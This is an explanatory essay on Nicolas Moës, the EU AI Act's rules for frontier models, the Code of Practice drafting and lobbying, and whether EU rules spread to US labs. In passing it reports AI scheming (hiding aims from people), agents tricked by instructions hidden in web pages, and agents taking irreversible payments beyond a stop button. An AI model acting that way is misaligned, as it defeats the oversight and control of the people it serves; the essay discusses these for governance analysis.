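# Nicolas Moës on the Brussels effect and EU rules as global governance of frontier AI

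## Who Nicolas Moës is, what EU law asks of AI developers, and what the Brussels effect means

Nicolas (Nick) Moës is a Belgian economist and the executive director of The Future Society, a think tank that works on AI governance. Since 2026 he has also been vice-chair of the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the European Union on enforcing its rules for the most capable AI models. Moës argues that the companies behind those models should be subject to binding rules and outside scrutiny, and that Europe should set the rules.

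The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been law since 2024. It covers many uses of AI, and one part deals with general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Several of the leading frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable of these models, are American. If EU rules also shape what those labs do outside Europe, it will most likely be through the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU because companies want access to its market, without treaty or coercion.

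### Moës's career

Moës took a master's degree in economics at Oxford. According to the Foresight Institute's *Nick Moës*, his thesis was about how to design institutions that could resolve the tragedy of the commons on a global scale. In a tragedy of the commons, each party gains by overusing a shared resource until all of them lose it. He then joined Bruegel, an economic policy think tank in Brussels, where he worked on EU technology and innovation strategy. He published mostly on AI and automation there, but also researched trade and investment, EU-China relations, and transatlantic partnerships.

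While the EU was drafting the AI Act, he worked on the text at The Future Society, a think tank, but had no vote on it. An older profile on the OECD's AI policy site, *Nicolas Moës*, lists his titles from that period as head of operations and EU AI policy, and director for European AI governance, and his main concern as the Act's drafting and enforcement. He now advises on enforcing a law he spent years trying to shape, which is relevant when he vouches for it.

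Moës also represented Belgium on two committees that write technical standards for AI, one at the International Organization for Standardization and one (CEN-CENELEC JTC 21) shared by two European standards bodies. According to the Foresight Institute, this work ended in 2024. The World Economic Forum's profile, *Nicolas Moës*, still lists it as current, but the Foresight profile includes newer roles and is probably more up to date. Such committees matter in Europe because a company that follows an officially recognised European standard gains a legal advantage under the AI Act.

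### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The AI Act uses the word "provider" for a company that develops a model or system and places it on the EU market. Article 2, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also applies the rules to providers outside the EU that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, so a lab in San Francisco that offers its model in the EU has the same duties as one in Paris.

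The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. They must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting works whose owners have reserved their rights. They must also publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office. Only this summary has to be public. Providers that release a model openly, with its weights (the numbers that training produces) and a free licence, are exempt from the first two duties unless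 the model poses systemic risk.

None of this limits what a dangerous model may do. The safety rules depend on whether a model poses "systemic risk". The Act's definition of that term, shown in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, has three parts. The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread widely through the chain of companies and people who use the model.

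A model can enter this class in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. It may have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten million billion billion individual sums. The Commission may also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

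The threshold is easy to apply because a company can estimate its training computation before anyone has tested the finished model. It is also crude, because it doesn't measure what the model can do. The law allows for errors in both directions. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a provider above the threshold may try to show that its model does not present a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a capable model that used less computation as posing a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as training methods and hardware improve, without waiting for Parliament to pass a new law.

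Article 55 then adds four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, selling it or using it;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies;
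- protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it depends on, against cyberattack.

Two limits on these duties matter for Moës's argument. Article 55 leaves testing to the company and does not require a licence before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. So a lab's most advanced internal system may fall outside the definition, even though the lab must assess risks from developing the models it sells.

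### The Code of Practice

Providers cannot tell from phrases such as "state of the art" and "adequate" cybersecurity what will satisfy the AI Office. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 after a disputed drafting process, is meant to settle much of this. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to the duties in Article 53 and are for all providers of general-purpose models, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains. The third, on safety and security, is only for providers of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, what it covers includes how far a model can act autonomously and what happens when companies use the model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision.

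No company has to sign the Code, but the duties behind it come from the Act and bind companies whether or not they sign. This makes them different from a voluntary safety promise, which no law obliges a company to make or keep. The Code is not meant to add to the Act's duties, and a company that decides whether to sign is choosing how to prove that it meets them.

The strongest proof of compliance is meeting a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request. This gives the provider a presumption of conformity, meaning the law assumes it complies with the duties the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, a provider may rely on the Code, though signing brings no such presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) points out. A provider that uses neither has to show the Commission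 some other adequate means of compliance. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers that take this last route, and it must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Act therefore puts pressure on providers to sign.

### Enforcement and the Scientific Panel

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaching them only since 2 August 2026, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the most consequential change as a delay to the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, those used for sensitive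 purposes such as recruitment or policing. The delay did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model through a software interface or its source code, and lets the Commission appoint outside experts to do so. These evaluations are meant to address the weakness of self-testing, but they happen only when the AI Office decides to conduct them.

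*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request steps towards compliance, to request measures against a systemic risk where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, and to have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a provider offers safety commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can also issue a decision that makes them binding on that provider alone.

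The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. The breach must be intentional or negligent, and refusing to provide information or access is also punishable. The provider has a right to be heard before any fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

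The Scientific Panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on how to evaluate models and which ones to class as posing systemic risk. The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms, on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 90* also entitles the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" on its own initiative if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the test for systemic risk.

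*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to process it, and may close it without further steps. If a third of the members agree, the panel can also ask the European Commission to demand information from a provider, but the AI Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. The panel can therefore alert the regulator to a problem but cannot order a company to do anything. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, how well humans can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

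The European Commission reports that the panel's members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Moës as vice-chair. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission makes the formal appointment on the panel's recommendation. The regulation gives the vice-chair no separate powers. Members serve in a personal capacity, must be independent of AI providers and may not disclose confidential information from their work. Moës therefore does not speak for the panel in public, and neither does The Future Society in its publications. Those publications also do not necessarily reflect Moës's personal opinions.

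### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect". According to Crum's summary of her account in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), the EU raises standards in markets elsewhere by adopting ambitious product standards of its own.

Bradford names five conditions for the Brussels effect. The regulating power needs a large consumer market, so that companies lose a great deal by staying away. It needs regulatory capacity, which is the expertise and legal means to write and enforce rules. It has to want strict standards, because a company that meets the strictest rules in the world will usually meet the laxer ones too. The target of the rules must be "inelastic", meaning that producers cannot easily divert their business away from the regulated market. European customers stay in Europe even if a firm moves its headquarters elsewhere. Production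 must also be "non-divisible", which means that separate versions for Europe and the rest of the world would be so difficult or expensive to make that a single standard is cheaper.

Market size, capacity and strictness describe the EU, while the other two conditions depend on the product, so the effect can be strong in one industry and absent in another. If a company can cheaply make a separate European version, even a huge European market gives it no reason to change what it sells elsewhere.

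The standard example in digital policy is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Companies such as Apple and Google came to apply its standards worldwide, which Crum attributes partly to the difficulty of separating internet data flows by country. The GDPR also inspired California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 and a Brazilian data protection law of 2020. Other countries had a practical reason to meet its standards, since they wanted data to keep flowing to and from the EU. Before the EU adopted the final AI Act, Bradford suggested in *Digital Empires* (2023) that AI might be the next field for the Brussels effect, but Crum doubts that it will be.

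The GDPR influenced Apple and Google through the de facto Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide because following one standard is cheaper or simpler than following several. It influenced California and Brazil through the de jure effect, in which other governments model their laws on the EU's. Both effects are distinct from the legal obligation to follow EU law, which applies to anyone who sells in the EU.

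Suppose a lab in California releases one model worldwide. When it reports a serious incident to the AI Office, it is only obeying the law of a market where it sells. If Article 55 leads it to run safety tests it would otherwise have skipped, and it then fixes the model for its customers in Chicago and Delhi too, the Brussels effect is de facto. If the Indian parliament later copies the testing duty into its own law, the effect is de jure. A lab that keeps the model out of Europe, or builds a separate version for European customers, may comply fully with EU law without changing anything for users elsewhere.

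## Why Moës wants binding rules instead of voluntary commitments

Moës made his case for binding rules in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* in November 2023, the week the UK held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU institutions were due to settle the last details of the AI Act the following month. He argued that the most advanced models carry grave risks, and that fewer than a dozen companies create those risks when they design and train the models. In his view, the businesses that buy the models can neither remove the risks nor force the developers to do so, and the developers want to assess their own safety in private. He concluded that the law should put duties on the developers and let outsiders check their work.

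### Grave risks, and a panel to study them

Moës named two extreme dangers. People could lose control of AI systems that become fully autonomous, and malicious users of the most powerful models could cause a pandemic or a nuclear war. He also linked existing systems to harms including bias, misinformation, threats to copyright and weaker privacy. He complained that people who worry about one kind of harm spend more time attacking those who worry about the other than holding the industry to account.

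Moës's evidence for the extreme dangers was mostly testimony. In 2022, while working on a code of conduct for industry, he and his colleagues began holding workshops with technical staff from large technology companies. The workshops convinced him that the staff's concern was real. He said some were depressed and others were quitting.

That is evidence that the employees were sincere, not that they were right. Research on loss of control has been disputed too. In July 2025, *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, in the newsletter Transformer, reported on two new papers about "scheming", in which an AI system pursues its own aims and hides them from people. In one, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute compared the field to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, and criticised its reliance on anecdote and its weak theory. In the other, Google DeepMind tested frontier models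 for two abilities that scheming would need, stealth and awareness of their own situation, and found neither at a concerning level.

The evidence on misuse has become much stronger since then. The Innovator's *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts* describes how, by May 2026, Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system without human help. This supports only part of what Moës feared, because a model that can break into computers can't necessarily start a pandemic. But doubt about the rest is a poor reason to oppose requiring tests, because testing is how anyone would find out. Moës also wanted companies to answer for present harms, so his argument doesn't depend entirely on the extreme cases.

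In October 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and Inflection, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Computer scientists and researchers would run it and regularly evaluate the state of AI, its risks and its likely timelines. Moës called the idea "too weak" and compared it to being in a room on fire and deciding to study the fire. He did not object to the research, but wanted a stronger response "in parallel" to reduce harms that were already occurring and for which nobody was accountable.

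Schmidt and Suleyman's panel was only meant to evaluate. The Scientific Panel that Moës now helps lead also has no power over companies, but it advises a regulator that does.

### Why the duties should fall on developers

In the interview, Moës named Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and "maybe Baidu" as the providers of very capable models. These upstream companies develop the models that downstream companies use or build into products. The upstream companies choose the training data, including any copyrighted works in it. Their decisions also affect how biased a model is and whether it can help design a biological weapon or manipulate children. A bank that builds a customer service tool on such a model can restrict what the tool does, but it had no say in those decisions.

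The developer can also change the model later through an update, which Moës said breaks the procurement rules of many European companies. He argued that if the law put no duties on developers, liability would by default fall on Europe's established businesses. He thought this would be unfair, because those businesses had not caused the risk, and economically counterproductive, because they could do nothing about it.

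The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a blueprint that Moës worked on and that the organisation published that September, turns this reasoning into a scheme for the AI Act. It separates general-purpose models from the generative AI systems that other companies build on them, and sorts both into three tiers:

| Tier | Providers at the time | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
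| Type-II models, the cutting edge of general-purpose AI | about 10 | the full set |
| Type-I models, other general-purpose models | about 14, of which 6 also had Type-II models | a subset |
| Generative AI systems | more than 400 | a smaller subset |

Allowing for the overlap, about 18 companies would have had the model-level duties, while hundreds of smaller businesses would have had lighter ones. The blueprint assigns duties by how general a model's capabilities are, which it treats as a good predictor of the model's risk. Since generality is hard to measure, the blueprint proposes using training computation as a stand-in until better measures exist. The final AI Act has a similar structure, though this alone doesn't show how much the blueprint influenced it.

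Google (2023) opposed tiers in a lobbying paper published a month after the blueprint. It argued that safety, quality and the effect on fundamental rights depend on what a company uses a model for. Google therefore wanted the AI Act to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses, and said that tiers for the underlying technology would upset the law's balance between innovation and safety. This is partly right, because the same model can summarise a novel or rank job applicants, and only the second use can keep someone out of a job. But a rule about high-risk uses would not help much against a person who asks a model how to make a pathogen, because no business has chosen that use or is there to assess it. The developer is the obvious party to regulate for dangers of that kind.

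Google's objection is stronger against the claim that the risks arise only upstream. Kathrin Gardhouse and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society give two examples of risks that arise downstream in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026). An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that trick an agent into harmful actions when it reads the page. Several agents can also cause harm together even if no single output is harmful. As Gardhouse and Oueslati read the Act, only model providers must address misuse, while companies that offer agents face only general cybersecurity requirements. So some downstream companies probably need more duties as well. Moës can accept this, since he objected to developers pushing *all* responsibility downstream.

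Buyers also have more options than Moës allowed for in 2023. They can switch supplier or run an openly released model on their own computers. In May 2026 he recommended that EU countries negotiate the prices and terms of AI contracts together, perhaps with other countries such as Brazil, and rely more on open-source technology. This is consistent with his earlier claim that no customer could impose its will "on its own". But collective bargaining mostly protects the buyers who take part. A hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the model's developer, so it would have had no chance to negotiate the model's safeguards.

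### Students grading their own homework

Moës said that AI companies publicly acknowledge serious risks and say they welcome scrutiny, but then refuse to let third parties examine their work. According to him, they argue that governments lack the expertise, so each company should assess itself. He compared this to asking students to grade their own homework. He wanted outsiders who could understand the models, cross-examine the companies' evidence and stop reckless developments. He also complained that OpenAI and Anthropic warned of AI cyber weapons while refusing basic measures such as quality management, checks on who their customers are, and policies to prevent major accidents.

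The companies had a point about expertise, because the people who know most about a new model usually work for its developer, and public bodies have trouble matching their salaries. Moës treated this as an open problem in 2023. He suggested that the future AI Office have independent funding and draw on vetted specialists from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the EU had set up to help enforce its Digital Services Act. The AI Act now allows the Commission to bring in outside experts, which partly addresses the problem. The shortage of expertise in government is also a reason to hire independent evaluators, and it does not justify making the developer the only judge.

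Some prominent industry figures have since come to support outside scrutiny. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked for third-party evaluators and a waiver from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Clegg, once Meta's head of global affairs, used nearly the same image as Moës that month. But Clegg also called the AI Act a "dog's dinner" built before ChatGPT, which suggests that someone can accept Moës's complaint about self-assessment and still reject the law he favours.

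Clegg's criticism is part of a wider objection that AI rules go out of date too quickly. Anthropic raised this objection in July 2025, in a proposal for lighter regulation that Transformer quotes. The company wrote that methods for evaluating models become outdated within months, so rigid government standards would be counterproductive. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) agrees that no AI Act can be future-proof. It proposes that the law set thresholds, such as a number of reported incidents or a level of compliance costs for small companies, and require lawmakers to revise it when one is crossed.

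The critique by Gardhouse and Oueslati is awkward for Moës because it comes from his own organisation, though he did not co-write it. They conclude that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. The Act requires accuracy, which can only be measured against a correct answer, and there is none when an agent allocates housing assistance while balancing speed against fairness. The Act also requires a "stop button", but stopping an agent may not be enough, because it may already have placed orders or made payments that nobody can reverse.

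These two examples come from the rules for high-risk systems. The duties on the most capable models use broader terms, so they go out of date more slowly, but Gardhouse and Oueslati find them vague. Developers don't know, for instance, what a compliant plan against loss of control would look like for an agent. Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards that cover agents and guidance from the AI Office for model providers, neither of which requires a new law.

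Voluntary commitments also become outdated. A company can revise its own policy as soon as the evidence changes, which is an advantage over legislation, but it can also loosen the policy when a competitor gets ahead.

### How companies kept their promises

Governments first tried voluntary commitments. In July 2023, seven US companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. These included having people inside and outside the company test models before release, protecting model weights against theft, and reporting publicly on what their models could and could not do. Other companies joined later, bringing the total to 16.

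At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, several developers agreed to let governments test new models, though again no law required it. That week Moës dismissed the outcome as "self-imposed, self-assessed commitments" and asked why so few independent civil society groups had been there. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a partly different group of 16 companies went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework, state what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

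In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored the public disclosures of all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little above half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

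These scores show that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its promise. This is close to Moës's complaint, and it would be a problem even if every company were honest. A low score here does not prove that a company broke its promise, because a developer that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about how it does so would score zero. There are also decent reasons to publish little about security.

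Elon Musk's company xAI is a clearer example. It signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried them out. When xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025, Transformer noted that the company did not appear to have released any safety information about the model. The Seoul commitments included no penalty for failing to release it.

OpenAI's score of 83% suggests that a company can do much of what it promised without a legal duty. The EU's Code of Practice also builds on a voluntary promise, since it requires signatories to write and follow the kind of safety framework that companies promised in Seoul. Voluntary commitments may work best as a first draft of later rules. But the gap between OpenAI's score and the average suggests that promises alone are unlikely to bring the whole industry to a similar standard.

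### When companies help to write the rules

The hardest problem for Moës is that companies can also weaken a binding law. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based on insider interviews and lobbying papers, says this began with the Act. By its account, negotiators severely weakened most of the binding duties on general-purpose AI during a 36-hour session in December 2023 and left important safeguards to a code of practice. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, so they are hardly neutral, but they describe the drafting of that Code in unusual detail.

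Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had appointed 13 experts to draft the Code from September 2024, with plenary sessions and workshops for around 1,000 participants. The model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs of the working groups. The reported invitation list included fifteen US companies, nearly half the total. Other organisations could not attend these workshops and, according to the investigation's sources, never received the minutes. In their own meetings, they had to submit questions in advance for others to vote on and could respond to a speaker only with emojis.

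Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but they had more direct access to the people writing the text. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all.

The investigation also found that Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to move from the list of risks that developers must assess to a list of optional ones. The third draft made that change. The investigation found that on copyright, a duty to investigate datasets bought from others became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information about them. A change that follows a request was not necessarily caused by it, though the matching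 text makes coincidence less likely. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights organisation WITNESS objected that the same draft moved away from outside evaluation as the default, the measure closest to Moës's concern.

In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in June shortly before the Code itself, former Commission director Paul Nemitz and Future Society researcher Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. They argued that some in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, so each company could threaten not to sign unless the text became weaker. Meta had announced in February, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. Its head of international affairs called the Code "unworkable and infeasible", according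 to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (2025).

The final Code came out on 10 July 2025. In a statement quoted by Transformer, The Future Society said that providers had obtained "unilateral discretion over the most fundamental aspects of risk management". Companies were now responsible for identifying systemic risks and for setting the thresholds beyond which a risk was unacceptable. The statement was the organisation's and not Moës's own, but the outcome it criticises is close to what he had wanted to avoid. In 2023 he had asked for "simple but concrete rules" on the levels of safety and quality that developers must reach. If developers choose their own thresholds, they set the standard as well as judge whether they meet it.

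The charge is somewhat too strong. The Code lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires outside evaluators if a new model might pose a greater risk than models already on the EU market.

Industry, meanwhile, thought the same text too strict. In *AI Act* (2025), the technology industry association CCIA Europe said that it "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". Google agreed to sign. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it acknowledged that the final version suited Europe's economic goals better than the first, but it still feared that the Act and the Code would slow AI in Europe. The French developer Mistral called the rules "manageable" and said it would sign, which made it harder for much larger companies to argue that they could not cope.

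Each side had reason to complain whatever the Code contained, so complaints from both do not prove that it struck the right balance. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that model providers had won important concessions and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code. He and his fellow co-chair of the Parliament's working group on the Act acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had shaped the drafting, though they thought the result balanced, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

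*How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Flores Moleón, 2026) compares the Act and the Code with the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and warns of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Capture could leave the public worse off than an honest voluntary pledge would, because a company could present its own judgement as compliance with EU law. But a company already controls a voluntary pledge without capturing anyone, because it writes the text and decides whether it has kept it. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can still ask whether a company's chosen threshold satisfies Article 55, and the Commission can fine the company if the threshold does not.

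## Whether EU rules change how US AI developers work worldwide

In his 2023 interview with The Innovator, Moës said that US technology companies were asking their own government to regulate them while "lobbying very hard" against regulation in the EU. He thought they knew that the EU, unlike the US, could pass a law with real oversight. The later lobbying over the Code of Practice fits that account, but it is poor evidence that EU rules change how companies work worldwide, because a company would also fight a rule that cost it money only in Europe.

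Moës does not appear to have argued publicly, using the term, that the Brussels effect will spread the AI Act's rules. He knows the idea, as *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) lists him among more than twenty people thanked for comments and discussion. The description of Audible's *AI Policy Landscape for Frontier Models*, a podcast episode with him, includes among its topics why the Act is a "robust and far-sighted model" for regulating frontier AI. That sounds more like a law for other governments to copy than a prediction about companies. The claim that European rules would change how American labs work everywhere is therefore an inference from his other views, chiefly that a few companies create the gravest risks and that Europe should set those companies' duties.

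### Bradford's conditions applied to frontier models

The EU has around 450 million consumers, and a lab that left would give them up to its rivals. Still, leaving is easier for a lab than for a carmaker with factories and dealers in Europe. A lab can also take the milder step of releasing a model or feature later in Europe than elsewhere. According to an opinion article in The Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, some US companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning their services only for Europe or making separate European versions. The size of the market gives a lab a good reason to comply in Europe, but not necessarily anywhere else.

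A lab could also stay and break the rules. If its worldwide turnover is $50 billion, the 3% cap on fines comes to $1.5 billion. But the law uses turnover in the preceding financial year, while headlines about AI companies often give annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. If the lab's turnover had tripled in a year to reach $50 billion, the cap would be only about $500 million. A lab might accept a fine of that size to stay ahead of a competitor. An order to withdraw its model would be harder to accept, because it would put all the lab's European revenue from that model at risk.

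The EU's capacity to enforce its rules is more doubtful. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 people worked on AI safety. The EU was expanding the office by the end of July, according to Fortune (2026), but in October *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) still reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. A unit this small will depend partly on tips from people who see the labs' work up close. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, reports that the AI Office has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for downstream companies.

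As Siegmann and Anderljung point out, EU rules can only have an effect abroad where they are stricter than other rules. The EU is stricter than the US federal government, which has no law comparable to the AI Act, though some state laws overlap with it. But the Code is less strict than it could be, because it lets companies set many of their own risk thresholds.

European demand is fairly inelastic in Bradford's sense, because a lab cannot move its customers elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung add that customers outside Europe matter. If complying makes a product worse or more expensive, a company has more reason to sell a different version outside Europe. Few customers would notice extra security around a model's weights, but many would notice if the model refused more of their requests.

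The effect of EU rules on how US developers work elsewhere depends mostly on whether a lab can cheaply split its product by region. Developing a frontier model is very expensive, but a lab can then serve copies of it worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung call changing a fundamental feature early in development "early forking", and it can leave a company maintaining two versions in parallel. Few labs would want to train a second frontier model just for Europe. But much of what the AI Act requires happens after training, and a lab can confine some of that to Europe.

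| Duty | Can a lab confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Protect the model against theft and attack | Hardly, because a thief could take the same weights from a server in any country |
| Test the model and assess its risks | The findings apply wherever the lab offers the same model, but the lab can choose where to act on them |
| Reduce the risks | A change made in training reaches every user, while a filter on requests can operate in one region |
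| Report incidents and supply documents | Yes, because these go to the AI Office |

EU rules are therefore most likely to have a worldwide effect when they lead a lab to improve its security or make changes during training. But a lab that already guards its weights well may not need to change its security.

### Two forecasts from 2022

In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung disagreed with Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, about how far the AI Act would reach. The Commission's draft did not yet include duties specific to general-purpose models, so neither side was forecasting the effect of Article 55.

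Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively thought that parts of the law would likely have a de facto effect, especially among large US companies selling high-risk systems. They estimated that high-risk systems make up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They also suggested that developers of foundation models (an earlier term for much the same thing as general-purpose models) might want products built on their models to meet EU requirements by default, because their business customers would need to sell those products in Europe.

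Engler predicted a more limited effect in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He expected manufacturers of products such as medical devices to follow EU rules worldwide, because separate production lines are expensive, though foreign companies and governments would help shape the technical standards. For software that makes decisions about people, he expected the Act to affect international platforms more widely than local systems. LinkedIn would find it hard to run separate algorithms for Europe because its network of users crosses borders. A firm that builds a different hiring model for each client could follow the Act for its European clients and skip the expensive parts, such as human oversight, for the rest.

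By Engler's own test, a frontier model looks more like LinkedIn than like the hiring software, because the same model can serve every country. His scepticism applies better to the software around the model, such as filters and user settings, which a lab can vary by country.

The two sides were also closer than their conclusions suggest. When they debated in November 2022, Anderljung wondered if they agreed on everything except how to summarise their views (Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, *Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"*). Anderljung, who now sits on the Scientific Panel with Moës, also said the EU could undermine its own influence by making developers retrain their models on European data. The European version would then become a separate product, which developers would have less reason to sell elsewhere.

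### A watermark that Anthropic applies worldwide

The clearest case so far of a de facto effect on a US lab concerns labelling AI-generated content rather than systemic risk. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark such content in a machine-readable form. The duty began on 2 August 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives 2 December as the deadline for older models.

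Anthropic responded by watermarking the text its Claude models write. A model normally uses a random number to choose between words that would do equally well. With the watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the few preceding words. This leaves a pattern that readers cannot see but anyone with the key can detect.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says the company added the watermark to comply with the AI Act, and applied it globally because "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region". This is an example of Bradford's non-divisibility. Anthropic says it will keep evaluating other approaches, so the effect could end if a regional version becomes practical. In early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* still described the marking as worldwide.

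Mike Masnick of Techdirt wrote that many people were upset about the watermark and that Anthropic seemed to have gone further than the law required. Complaints from customers outside Europe would give the company a reason to limit the watermark to Europe. It has not done so, which makes the watermark a stronger example of the Brussels effect than if customers had wanted it.

EU law may not be the only cause. CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, notes that a very similar California act took effect on the same day and may also have required the watermark. Anthropic cites only the EU law in its explanation. By 2024, Google DeepMind had published a watermarking method, which Anthropic adapted, and had tested it on some users of its Gemini model. Google's own policy therefore explains at least the start of its watermarking. According to Axios, OpenAI has focused more on images and audio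 than on text.

The case fits Engler's forecast well. He expected websites to tell visitors worldwide when they were talking to a chatbot, because disclosure is a small technical change, while Siegmann and Anderljung saw only a "modest chance" that labels on AI-generated content would spread worldwide. Engler also expected such disclosures to have little impact. A watermark can help a newspaper check where a text came from, but it doesn't stop a model from breaking into a computer. Access to the detection tool is also uneven. Anthropic's examples of eligible organisations include civil society groups in the EU, but not those elsewhere.

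### Evidence of changes in safety practice

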